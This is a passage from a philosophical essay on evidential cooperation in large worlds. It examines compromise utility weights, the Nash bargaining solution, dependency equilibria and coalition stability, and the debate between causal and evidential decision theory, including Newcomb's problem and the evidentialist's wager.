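Oesterheld suggests that agents should settle on a shared goal before they consider particular acts. Each adopts a compromise utility function, which combines the cooperators' values, and pursues it in her own region. He assumes only that if every cooperator likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise ranks it at least as high. By a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, the compromise must then be a weighted sum,

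*U* = λ₁*u₁* + λ₂*u₂* + … + λₙ*uₙ*,

where *uᵢ* is the utility function of agent *i* and λᵢ is its weight. If all the values are additively separable, so is the sum. Each agent can then maximise her own region's part of it without knowing what the others are doing.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so an agent could even put all the weight on her own values. Treutlein proves that agents in different regions must use the same weights if the outcome is to be efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Weights act as exchange rates between values. Suppose a suffering reducer could produce 3 more units of art by giving up 1 unit of suffering reduction, while an art lover could produce 1 more unit of suffering reduction by giving up 1 unit of art. If the suffering reducer gives up 1 unit of suffering reduction and the art lover gives up 2 units of art,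 the world gains 1 unit of each. They can keep making such improvements until their exchange rates are equal, at which point they are maximising the same weighted sum.

In the cake game, give the three players weights of ½, ¼ and 1. A strawberry cake adds 1 to the weighted sum if player 2 or 3 eats it and ½ if player 1 does. A vanilla cake adds 1 if player 1 or 3 eats it and ¼ if player 2 does. Divisions B and C are efficient under these weights, with totals of 6, while A totals 5.5. The accidental result of 6, 8 and 1 also totals 6, so it is efficient too, although it is useless to player 3. Common weights prevent waste, but when several acts tie, the weights do not determine which one the agents should choose. The ties arise here because the players value cake linearly. Treutlein shows that if returns diminish smoothly enough, each agent has only one act that fits a given efficient outcome,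 and he expects exact ties to be rare in practice.

A compromise in which each agent favours her own values can leave both worse off than an impartial one. Suppose two agents each count their own values 1.5 times as much as the other's, and each can give up 1 unit to produce 1.4 units for the other. Both decline, so each gets 1 unit instead of 1.4. Oesterheld was moderately confident that such biased compromises are always inefficient, but had no proof. Treutlein proved it, assuming that values are additive and returns are smooth.

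The loss from a moderate bias can still be small when each agent favors her own values. The earlier pair of agents, with 100 units each and square-root returns, gain 41% from an even split. If each gives her own values twice the weight of the other's, she spends 80 units on her own values and 20 on the other's, and both still gain 34%. But if both mistakenly give the same agent's values twice the weight, that agent gets 17.9 and the other gets 8.9, which is less than the 10 she would have had without a deal.

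### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi proposed giving everyone's utility function equal weight. Oesterheld notes that this seems reasonable to someone who does not yet know which position in the multiverse she will occupy, which is roughly an updateless agent's perspective. But equal weights are meaningful only if all the utilities are in the same units. A utility function has no natural unit, because multiplying all its values by ten leaves the holder's preferences unchanged.

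In the cake game, the compromise depends heavily on the units used to measure each player's utility. If we add up the utilities in the table with equal weights, both strawberry cakes should go to player 2 and all four vanilla cakes to player 1, leaving player 3 with nothing. If we triple player 3's numbers, which doesn't change his preferences, all the vanilla cakes go to him and player 1 gets nothing.

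To put utility functions in common units, Oesterheld suggests scaling them so that they all have the same variance across the possible outcomes. Work by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord supports this rule because, under strong assumptions of ignorance, it gives every voter an equal chance of changing the decision.

Treutlein objects that the rule can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to produce 3 for player 2. Player 2's favorite act is already the best one for player 1, so player 2 has nothing to offer in return. The two players' utilities vary equally across the four possible outcomes, so scaling doesn't change which outcome has the highest sum, and that is the one where player 1 makes the sacrifice. Player 1 ends up with −1 when she could have had 0, and Treutlein thinks a rational player would refuse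 to take part.

That is right for a player who knows which position she is in. A player who thought she was equally likely to be in either would expect (−1 + 3) / 2 = 1 from the rule and accept it. Treutlein replies that even an updateless player has some beliefs about her position, and that the compromise must be worthwhile given those beliefs. This seems correct, but then whether the scaling rule is acceptable depends partly on how much the players know, or are willing to take into account.

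### The Nash bargaining solution

The alternative that Treutlein favours is to choose the outcome directly and let the weights follow from it. Let *dᵢ* be what agent *i* gets if there is no deal. Among the feasible outcomes that give every agent at least that much, the Nash bargaining solution is the outcome *x* with the largest product of gains,

(*x₁* − *d₁*) × (*x₂* − *d₂*) × … × (*xₙ* − *dₙ*).

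In the cake game, the players get 3, 3 and 1 without a deal. Let player 1 receive *v* vanilla cakes and player 2 receive *s* strawberry cakes, with the remaining 6 − *v* − *s* cakes going to player 3. The product is then

(2*v* − 3) × (4*s* − 3) × (5 − *v* − *s*).

The product of the players' gains is largest when *v* is about 2.42 and *s* about 1.67, which leaves player 3 with about 1.92 cakes. The players then gain 1.83, 3.67 and 0.92 units. The weights ½, ¼ and 1 follow from this solution, since they make each player's weighted gain about 0.92. Tripling player 3's numbers would triple the product for every division, so the best division would stay the same.

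Distant agents can only use a compromise that each of them can find on their own. Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because it stands out. One reason is that a few plausible conditions lead to it: no agent does worse than it would without a deal, no other outcome would help one agent without hurting another, the result does not depend on the units of utility or on which agent is which, and removing options that the agents would not have chosen changes nothing. Another reason is that a standard model of bargaining also leads to it. In this model, two parties take turns making offers, with a small chance each time that the talks break down. The result approaches the Nash solution as that chance approaches zero.

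He considers a rival rule by Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Suppose two of three players have the same values, and 1 unit of surplus must be divided between their values and the third player's. The rival rule gives half to each set of values. The Nash solution gives two-thirds to the values that two players share, which seems better for ECL, where some values have far more holders than others.

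To allow for uncertainty about who else exists, Treutlein follows Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in raising each gain to the power of the probability that an agent has the corresponding values. In one of his examples, three-quarters of agents hold one value, a quarter hold another, and returns grow with the square root of the resources spent. With a deal, every region puts about 85% of its resources into the more common value, and the two values get about 0.92 and 0.39, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 without one.

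Treutlein also reports that searches turn up more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on its rival, though he grants that this may be because Nash is famous and proposed his solution first. Economists have read one another's work, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an alien would find natural. The simplicity of the Nash formula is a better reason to think an alien would settle on it.

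### Beliefs that can support a compromise

A compromise is only worthwhile for an EDT agent if she expects the others to keep to it when she does, and not otherwise. *What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Alice thinks there is a probability α that Bob's choice is bound to match hers. Otherwise, he cooperates with probability γ whatever she does. The two acts are worth

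- cooperating: 3α + 3(1 − α)γ
- defecting: 1 + 3(1 − α)γ

She should cooperate if α is more than a third. γ doesn't affect this threshold because the payoffs are additively separable. Each player gets 3 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she herself defects. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the threshold would lie between a third and a half, depending on γ.

This determines what Alice should do given her beliefs about Bob. Game theorists look for equilibria, in which everyone's beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's act is best for her, holding the others' acts fixed. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. Similarly, when values are additively separable, agents in distant regions are in Nash equilibrium only if each serves her own values.

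The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defined a *dependency equilibrium* for players who treat their own acts as evidence. It assigns a probability to each combination of acts, such that any act with a positive probability has the highest expected payoff *conditional on the player choosing it*. Suppose Alice and Bob each believe that they will both cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect with probability 0.01. Each then expects a payoff of 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. The same holds as the probability of defection shrinks towards zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. The definition uses a shrinking probability because a player certain to cooperate could not calculate her expected payoff from defecting.

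Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. If each player believes that the other will almost certainly defect whatever she does, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 0.

Treutlein extends a result of Spohn's to cases where the agents are uncertain about each other's values. The result, which resembles the "folk theorems" about repeated games, is that any outcome at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. To prove this, he supposes the players believe that if one of them departs from the plan, the others are following the Nash equilibrium, so nobody expects to gain by departing. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore a dependency equilibrium if the default is for everyone to serve their own values.

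The theorem does not cover some generous plans. In one of Treutlein's examples, two values are equally common, and each agent can produce 3 units for her own value or 2 units for each of the two values. Agents with the same value act alike. With one other agent, an agent can expect at most 4 units for her value if she is generous and at least 4.5 if she is selfish, so no beliefs about the other agent can make generosity rational. With ten others, she could expect 22 units if she is generous and 18 if she is selfish.

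The theorem shows that an agent can expect a cooperative outcome without contradicting herself, but she can just as consistently expect any other division of the cakes in the table, including the one where everyone keeps their own. Agents need some other argument, such as the one about Schelling points, to choose among them. The theorem also gives no reason to think that real agents' choices are correlated, and Treutlein proves that if they are independent, only Nash equilibria remain. He also assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about one another's actions, which he calls too restrictive for agents who have no way to reach such agreement.

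An agent cannot first work out what her choice indicates about the other agents and then choose, because they are trying to work out the same thing about her, and her disposition to respond to them may affect what they conclude. Treutlein quotes a comment by Max Daniel on a draft that gives this as one reason to doubt that ECL has practical implications for humans.

### The default and the use of threats

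The Nash solution depends on what would happen without a deal. In ordinary bargaining, that is whatever the parties do if the talks fail. In ECL no talks take place, so it is unclear what the default should be. The obvious candidate is that everyone pursues their own values.

Nash considered another default, in which each party chooses what it would do without a deal in order to get a better share of the deal. Treutlein gives an example in which a woman and a man each get 3 if they pursue their own interests and 4 if they cooperate. The man also has a spiteful option that would leave her with −3 and him with 2.

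| | She gets | He gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Each pursues own interests** | 3 | 3 |
| **Nash solution with that as the default** | 4 | 4 |
| **He carries out his threat** | −3 | 2 |
| **Nash solution with the threat as the default** | 2.5 | 4.75 |

His threat leaves her worse off than she would be with no deal. Treutlein shows that this outcome is also a dependency equilibrium, supported by her belief that he would carry out the threat if she refused. Coherent beliefs can therefore support extortion as well as fair exchange.

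Treutlein doubts that threats should matter in ECL, because they require a party to commit itself to an act against its interests, and it seems reasonable for rational agents not to give in to them. Agents beyond our causal reach also cannot send us threats, so a threat could affect us only if we worked out for ourselves that they would make it. An agent who ignores such threats gives others no reason to adopt them. Treutlein still leaves the question open, because the arguments for using bargaining theory when no bargaining takes place might also apply to threats that nobody actually makes.

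### When a subgroup would do better alone

An agent who doesn't like the terms of a compromise can cooperate with some agents and ignore the rest, instead of accepting the terms or serving only herself. Game theorists call an outcome stable if no subgroup could make all its members better off by breaking away, and they call the set of stable outcomes the *core*.

The Nash solution can fall outside the core. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units for themselves, 2.5 for each of players 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 units for himself or 0.5 for each of the others.

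| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone serves their own values** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Nash solution for all three** | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| **Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3** | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Player 3 gains the most from the Nash solution and contributes nothing to the others, so players 1 and 2 have a reason to leave him out. The result without him is stable.

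Sometimes no stable outcome is at least as good for everyone as the default. In another of his examples, players 1 and 2 have separate projects that happen to benefit player 3, and a joint project that does not.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everyone serves their own values** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **A compromise that helps all three** | 6 | 6 | 17 |
| **Players 1 and 2 cooperate without player 3** | 8 | 8 | 5 |

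A stable outcome has to give players 1 and 2 the 8 each that they could get together, which is possible only if player 3 gets 5 instead of his 15. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the default.

He also shows that when values are additively separable, a stable outcome always exists if any subgroup thinking of leaving assumes that the others will form whichever efficient compromises of their own are worst for it. This pessimistic assumption gives subgroups less reason to leave. In the last example, player 3 can then count on only 5 units, so the outcome of 8, 8 and 5 is stable.

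Treutlein suggests building this into the default by setting each agent's default to the best she could do alone if the others formed whichever efficient compromises were worst for her. He says this leads to a stable bargaining solution, but it doesn't in his own first example. There, the default would still be 3 for each player, so players 1 and 2 would still abandon the Nash solution. A default that is already stable would work, as he points out elsewhere, since any outcome that improves on it for everyone is also stable. But the agents would first have to agree on a stable outcome to use as the default.

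Agents are more tempted to leave the wider compromise when they are surer of their positions. If player 1 knows that she is player 1, she loses nothing by adopting a rule of ignoring those who contribute little. An agent who doesn't know her position has a reason to reject that rule because, as noted earlier, others who adopt it may exclude her. This gives agents some reason to stay in the wider compromise, but only if they are unsure of their positions or reason updatelessly.

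### When no action is labelled "cooperate"

So far, the agents have known one another's options. Distant agents don't, and critics object that their options may differ too much for anyone to say which acts match. Suppose a distant agent can either keep $1 or give it up so that we get $10, and we can send him any amount, which he receives in full. If he gives up his $1, any transfer between $1 and $10 leaves both sides better off. How much should we send to make it most likely that he gives it up?

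The Nash solution is a transfer of $5.50, the value of *t* that maximizes (10 − *t*) × (*t* − 1). But he may also be able to keep his dollar and give us $1 at no cost to himself. We might regard that as his default, while he regards his default as keeping his dollar and giving us nothing. With our default, the solution is $5. The difference is small here, but with other numbers one side could consider an act generous when the other considers it the least it could expect.

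Defenders of ECL again reply that only the abstract commitment to cooperate has to match, which here means a commitment to serve the cooperators' combined values. They accept that the mismatch lowers the expected gains, and they know of unpublished arguments that it is severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

The reply deals with the mismatch between acts better than with the mismatch between weights. Two agents can make the same commitment and still combine the values differently. The square-root example suggests that mild differences cause only small losses, but it had only two values, and both agents understood them perfectly. Treutlein lists the losses from agents choosing different bargaining solutions as an open problem.

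### When influence runs in one direction

Our choice may be evidence about one agent's choice while a different agent's choice is evidence about ours. Even when two agents share the same beliefs, one's choice can be stronger evidence about the other's than the reverse. Suppose Alice cooperates with probability 50%, Bob cooperates with probability 10%, and they both cooperate with probability 9%. Alice is then 90% likely to cooperate if Bob does and about 46% likely if he defects. Bob is 18% likely to cooperate if Alice does and 2% likely if she defects.

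A deal is still possible if the less influential party gets better terms. Suppose Alice and Bob belong to two large, equally common groups with different values, and each can produce 3 units for the other's values by giving up 1. Alice has as much influence on Bob's group as on her own, while Bob has only a fifth as much on Alice's group as on his. If Bob's group gives up *y* units for each unit Alice's group gives up, the deal is good for Alice when 3*y* is greater than 1, and for Bob when 0.2 × 3 is greater than *y*. Both therefore benefit if *y* is between 1/3 and 0.6. In general, such a deal exists only if the product of the two influence ratios and the two rates of return is greater than 1. Here it is 1 × 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. If either has no influence on the other, the product is zero and no exchange can work.

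Agents can still cooperate when influence runs in a circle. Suppose Alice influences Bob, Bob influences Charlie, and Charlie influences Alice, with no influence in the opposite directions. If Alice helps Bob because she influences him, that is evidence that Bob helps Charlie for the same reason, which doesn't benefit her. If she instead helps Charlie because he influences her, that is evidence that Bob helps Alice because she influences him. So she should help Charlie. Finnveden has made a related argument.

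One-way influence may be common between civilisations that know different amounts. A civilisation that already knows what we chose has no influence on our choice, but our choice may still be evidence about what it does. By Alice's reasoning, it would have a reason to help us if it influences a third civilisation that could help it, but we would have no such reason to help it. We should instead help whichever civilisations influence us, and they may be much harder to identify.

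## Whether evidence about distant choices is a reason to act

Unlike a causal decision theorist, an agent who asks which civilisations influence her already accepts that a choice can matter because of what it indicates.

In the suffering reducer's case, the art lover in his distant region either will relieve the suffering there, which is worth 100 units to her, or he won't. If he does, she gets 101 units by working on her own goal and 100 by cooperating. If he doesn't, she gets 1 unit by working on her own goal and none by cooperating. She can't affect his choice, which he may have made a billion years ago. Cooperating makes her more hopeful that he will help, but it brings her no help she wouldn't have had anyway, and it leaves creatures in her own region suffering whom she could have helped.

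Suppose a friend who shares her goal could see both regions. Whatever he saw the art lover doing, he would tell her to get on with her own work. She knows this without asking, so if she cooperates, she is ignoring the advice of a better-informed friend. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, complained in 1981 that evidential decision theorists try to manage the news about things they can't control.

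If the friend told an evidentialist what he had seen, she would follow his advice, because her choice would no longer be evidence about it, as with the postal clerk's forecast. But the friend would also give the art lover the corresponding advice, and if both followed it, each would get 1 unit instead of 100. A causalist agrees with this calculation but replies that neither of them is choosing for both.

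### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually debate this using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000, so she should take one. Under CDT, she should take both, because the contents are already settled and, whatever they are, taking both gets her $1,000 more. In 1979, Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma against a copy is the same problem. The copy's choice takes the place of the prediction, and the four possible payoffs are the same in both problems.

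Players who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and those who take both with a thousand. Evidentialists ask causalists why they aren't rich if they are so rational. Lewis replied that the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally. In James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), a two-boxer explains that the predictor knew what kind of person she was and left her opaque box empty, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. On this view, the millionaire could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

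No experiment can settle this question. Oesterheld quotes Yudkowsky's remark that decision theories disagree only about the consequences of acts the agent did not perform. If an agent cooperates with her copy and gets $1,000,000, a causalist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that she could have had $1,001,000 by defecting.

Philosophers lean towards the causalist side. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014, about 30% favoured taking two boxes and 20% favoured one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour two. In their 2020 survey, the figures were about 39% and 31%. The one-boxing minority is large enough to make near-certainty in CDT hard to justify. But ECL is a harder case for evidentialists than Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has a record and people can see that one-boxers end up richer, whereas nobody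 has a record of what distant civilisations do when people on Earth cooperate.

### The smoking lesion

Causalists also point to cases in which acting on a correlation seems foolish. In the smoking lesion case, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, so giving up smoking wouldn't prevent the cancer. Most philosophers therefore think that someone who enjoys smoking should smoke, even though smoking is evidence of having the lesion.

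Oesterheld discusses a version by Yudkowsky that includes numbers. In it, a gene makes people want to chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, which gum helps to prevent.

| Chance of dying of an abscess | With the gene | Without the gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Chews gum** | 89% | 8% |
| **Doesn't chew gum** | 99% | 11% |

Suppose 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers carry the gene. Then about 85% of chewers die of an abscess and only about 15% of non-chewers do, although chewing lowers the risk for everyone. An evidentialist who went by the overall rates would refuse the gum and make her death more likely.

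Ellery Eells and, more recently, Arif Ahmed have defended EDT with the "tickle defence". The gene affects what people choose by making them want gum. An agent can notice this desire, or "tickle", before she decides. Once she knows she has it, chewing gives her no more evidence about her genes, and she should chew because it protects her. Ahmed stresses that EDT uses the agent's own conditional probabilities, which can differ greatly from the frequencies in a study. Oesterheld adds that the people in the study presumably didn't know about the study. If someone refuses gum because she has read the study and applied EDT, her refusal is little evidence of whether she has the gene, just as wet grass is little evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler has been on.

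This defence removes some of the correlation that ECL relies on. Suppose two distant agents are either both generous or both ungenerous by temperament, with equal probability. Generous agents cooperate 70% of the time and ungenerous ones 30%, and the two choices are otherwise independent. If one agent doesn't know her own temperament, the other is 58% likely to cooperate if she cooperates and 42% likely if she defects. Once she notices that she is generous, the other's probability is 70% whatever she does, so her choice is no longer evidence about the other's. The same happens with any shared trait that she can detect in herself before she decides, such as upbringing or mood.

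The tickle defence doesn't remove correlation that comes from the reasoning itself. Two near-copies may both know that they feel torn, but neither knows what she will conclude until she has finished reasoning, so her conclusion is still evidence about the other's. An ECL supporter can therefore accept the tickle defence, but she should base her estimate of her acausal influence only on similarities in how agents think the question through. This excludes many of the resemblances between people that make such influence seem plausible.

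Eells went further and argued that an evidentialist who knew her own beliefs and desires would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem too. If he is right, EDT does not support ECL. An evidentialist can reply in Newcomb's problem by pointing to the predictor's success with players who knew their own beliefs and desires well, but in ECL she can only argue that agents can't foresee their own conclusions.

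A supporter of ECL could also give up EDT for a theory that, like FDT, counts correlations between similar reasoners but not those in medical cases. Oesterheld mentions Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and Wolfgang Spohn's variant of CDT. Under either theory, an agent chews the gum but cooperates with her copy.

The tickle defence does not help in XOR blackmail, a case that Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares use against EDT. A homeowner hears that her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who knows the truth and never lies writes that he sends this letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or the house has termites and she won't pay. If she pays, the house must be sound, so an EDT agent pays, even though paying has no effect on the termites. If 1% of houses have termites,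 people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and those who would refuse lose $10,000.

Ahmed defends EDT even here. An updateless evidentialist can avoid the loss more easily, because a policy of refusing has the higher expected value before any letter arrives. The case is therefore hardest for someone who follows EDT but, like DiGiovanni, rejects updatelessness.

### Bets that a causalist loses

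CDT agents also lose money in some cases. In Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Bob offers the player two bets on a proposition he has written on a slip of paper. The proposition is that the past state of the world was such as to cause the player to take Bet 2 now.

| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes Bet 1** | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| **Takes Bet 2** | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

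The proposition is about the past, which the player can't affect. Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether the proposition is true or false, so Ahmed argues that a CDT agent has to take Bet 1. But she can work out beforehand that she will lose $1 if she takes it, because the past will not have caused her to take Bet 2 and the proposition will be false. She can also work out that taking Bet 2 would win her $1.

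Joyce questions whether this is a genuine decision problem. If the past already settles what the player will do, she may not be able to treat both bets as open to her while also holding the past fixed. Brian Hedden (2023) accepts Ahmed's point but thinks it applies only to decision theories based on causation. He prefers to ask what *would* have happened if the player had chosen otherwise, and on his view this gives her no reason to take Bet 1. Hedden's approach doesn't obviously help ECL, because someone who thinks the past would have been different if she had cooperated still needs a reason to think that civilisations beyond her causal reach would also have cooperated.

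Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2021) devised a case that does not depend on determinism. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

The buyer can buy only one box, so the seller will have left at most one empty. Whatever a CDT buyer thinks the prediction was, he must therefore believe that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he pays $1 for it. But the box he buys is empty 75% of the time, so he gets back 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average and loses 25 cents.

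In a second version, the seller comes to him on Monday, after she has made her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. He thinks about his Tuesday purchase as he would about any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it, so he pays. He is certain to end up poorer than he needed to be, because he could have kept the 20 cents and bought nothing on Tuesday.

Some causalists answer that agents should choose whole plans and stick to them. On Monday, the best plan is to pay nothing and buy nothing, and a buyer who keeps to it loses nothing. Gerard Rothfus (2021) has worked out a CDT of plans that avoids some of these problems, and an updateless version of CDT is also safe from this trick. The drawback for causalists is that on Tuesday the buyer must turn down a box he expects to make him 50 cents or more. This answer also doesn't help a buyer who has no chance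 to plan before the sale.

These cases are good reasons to doubt CDT, but they don't show that a suffering reducer should cooperate with the art lover. Both depend on a stipulated close connection between the agent's choice and what she is betting on. A causalist can adopt plans to protect herself against clever sellers and still think that her choice has no bearing on distant strangers.

### Near-copies and quantum branches

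FDT is an alternative to CDT and EDT, but it is unclear whether it supports ECL. Sylvester Kollin (2022) pointed out that an FDT agent might not cooperate with a near-copy. Such an agent considers what would follow if the function it computes had a different output. An exact copy computes the same function with the same inputs, but a near-copy with one different belief may, strictly speaking, be working on a different problem. If one calculator is adding 6288 and 1048 and another is adding 6289 and 1048, imagining a different answer on the first doesn't clearly determine what to imagine on the second.

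FDT's defenders want agents to cooperate with near-copies, and they can get this result by describing the function more abstractly, so that both players might be computing "what to do in a dilemma against someone like me". But the theory has no rule for how abstract the description should be. Under the narrowest description, an agent's choice settles only what her exact copies do, and they already share her values, while under the broadest it settles what everyone does who has ever faced the same general kind of question. An EDT agent avoids the problem because she can assign a probability to a match. Armstrong runs into a similar gap, since his principles for what identical copies should do no longer work when the agents differ, and he has to add self-confirming linkings.

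The earlier argument that a CDT agent would bind herself before being copied also applies if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true. On this interpretation, the world constantly splits into branches, so an agent today is the causal ancestor of a vast number of slightly different successors. Oesterheld argues that a causalist should therefore want her successors tomorrow and in 30 years to cooperate with one another.

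Her commitment covers only branches that split off after she makes it, so it leaves out even those that split off last year. She gains most from it if her values are likely to drift, since the commitment could still lead a successor who had come to care about art to help reduce suffering.

A causalist might also one-box in Newcomb's problem if she thinks she could be inside the predictor's simulation of her. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it, which gives her a reason to do so if she cares about the real player's winnings. The same could apply to a civilisation that predicts us by simulating us, but she would have to assign a substantial probability to being in such a simulation and to the civilisation helping those who cooperate.

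### The evidentialist's wager

*The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that an altruist who is undecided between EDT and CDT should usually act as EDT requires, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be true. Three of its five authors, Oesterheld, Carl Shulman and Treutlein, had each arrived at the argument independently.

In a moral version of Newcomb's problem, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected the agent to take only B, and otherwise none. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), taking only B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives in expectation, while taking both saves 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, or 8.8 fewer. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking only B saves exactly one life fewer than taking both.

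Suppose she gives EDT a probability of 1% and CDT 99%. Weighting the stakes by these probabilities gives 0.088 lives for taking one box and 0.99 for taking both, so she should take both. Now suppose that other agents face the same problem, and that her taking one box is evidence that each of them is one percentage point more likely to do the same. Under EDT, each of these agents adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes. Under CDT they add nothing, because she doesn't cause their choices. The two options break even when the stakes under EDT reach 99 lives, which takes (99 − 8.8) / 0.088 = 1,025 other agents.

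The calculation assumes she has some credence in EDT, which is easy to accept because philosophers are divided. Credence in FDT also counts in cases where an FDT agent would take one box.

It also relies on the claim that an agent who is uncertain about decision theory should hedge, giving more weight to a theory when more is at stake under it. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues consider two cases. In the first, box A holds $980,000 for certain, and box B holds $1,000,000 if the 99% reliable predictor expected the player to take only B. Under EDT, both options are worth $990,000, while under CDT, taking both boxes is worth $980,000 more than taking only B. Even someone who is 90% sure of EDT should surely take both. In the second case, box A is empty. The two options are equal under CDT, but taking only B is worth $980,000 more under EDT, so even someone who is 90% sure of CDT should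 take only B. Neither theory on its own gives both verdicts.

These cases show only that it matters which other theories might be true. The paper uses two more problems to show that the size of the stakes matters too. In one, the opaque box may hold a million doses of the cure, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Most people feel that they should leave the gum. In the other, the opaque box may hold a million doses and some gum, and the transparent box holds a million doses for certain. Here it seems right to take both. The paper also reports an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake under EDT.

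They admit that hedging leads to a regress. An agent who is unsure about decision theories should also be unsure about how to hedge between them, then about how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. She should also give some credence to the view that she should follow whichever theory she finds most likely, which rules out hedging. They assume this problem has a solution, so their conclusion is about what to do if hedging is right.

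### Comparing stakes between theories

The wager also requires that a life saved under EDT count as much as a life saved under CDT. Such comparisons are difficult between moral theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they are easier here, because EDT and CDT both take the agent's values as given and differ only in which probabilities they use to calculate an act's expected value.

One objection draws on total and average utilitarianism. If we set the two theories equal in a world with one person, then in a world with *n* people, giving each person a unit of welfare is worth *n* times as much under the total view, so the total view outweighs the average view almost everywhere. Many philosophers think this shows that the comparison is unfair. MacAskill and colleagues reply that using the same values for EDT and CDT can also work against EDT. Suppose an agent in a Newcomb problem will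 give her winnings to an effective charity, with $10,000 in the sure box and $20,000 possible in the other. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. Under CDT, $10,000 is at stake with or without the twin. Under EDT, the twin reduces the amount at stake from $9,600 to $4,800.

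This answers the charge that the comparison favours EDT by definition, but it doesn't fully address the underlying worry, because MacAskill and colleagues expect such cases to be rare, so in practice EDT would still outweigh CDT almost every time. Their better argument is that if an altruist thinks a rescued stranger matters equally whichever decision theory is correct, she has no reason to use different scales for the two theories.

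The evil twin also raises the question of how many other agents have opposite values. If they are as common as agents with her values, and correlate with her equally, then the good and the harm that the two groups do cancel out, and the stakes under EDT fall back to her own 8.8 lives. MacAskill and colleagues reply that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. But if she doesn't know whether the good or the harm is greater, her *expected* stakes are still low, however large the real imbalance may be. She needs a reason to expect more allies than opponents. She has one, since she is herself an example of an agent with both her way of reasoning and her values, and similar reasoners may generally have similar values.

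This tendency strengthens the wager in Newcomb's problem but weakens it in ECL. A suffering reducer wants agents with *other* values to reason as she does. In the earlier model of a million agents, sharing $3 was worth about $9 more to her under EDT than keeping $1, if her influence on agents with other values was half as strong as on her allies. Under CDT, sharing costs her 97 cents. So she should share if she gives EDT a probability of more than about 9%, and with a billion agents, a probability of about one in 10,000 is enough. But if the influence ratio is below a third, she should keep the dollar under EDT too, so the two theories agree and hedging between them gives her no reason to share. The wager is an answer to people who doubt EDT, but not to Buhler or DiGiovanni, who doubt the correlation.

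### The charge of fanaticism

The wager requires less credence in EDT when the universe is larger. In the moral version of Newcomb's problem, with an influence of one percentage point on each agent, it requires about 11 million other agents if one's credence in EDT is one in a million, and about 11 trillion if it is one in a trillion. MacAskill and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives, about 900 times the 11 trillion needed. They conclude that any credence above zero is enough in an infinite universe, on one leading way of comparing infinite amounts of value.

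Philosophers call a way of deciding fanatical if any probability of a large enough prize, however tiny, outweighs a guaranteed good. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If you accept that a large enough reward outweighs any doubt that he will deliver it, he can always promise enough to get your wallet.

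Defenders of ECL who have considered the charge agree that it applies to someone who is almost certain of CDT and cooperates only because of the wager. They are also uncomfortable with betting on philosophical views that one finds absurd, but they don't think anyone should be that certain of CDT. That is a fair reply, given how evenly philosophers are divided. An agent who gives EDT a 20% chance and cooperates because of the stakes is acting much like someone who buys insurance.

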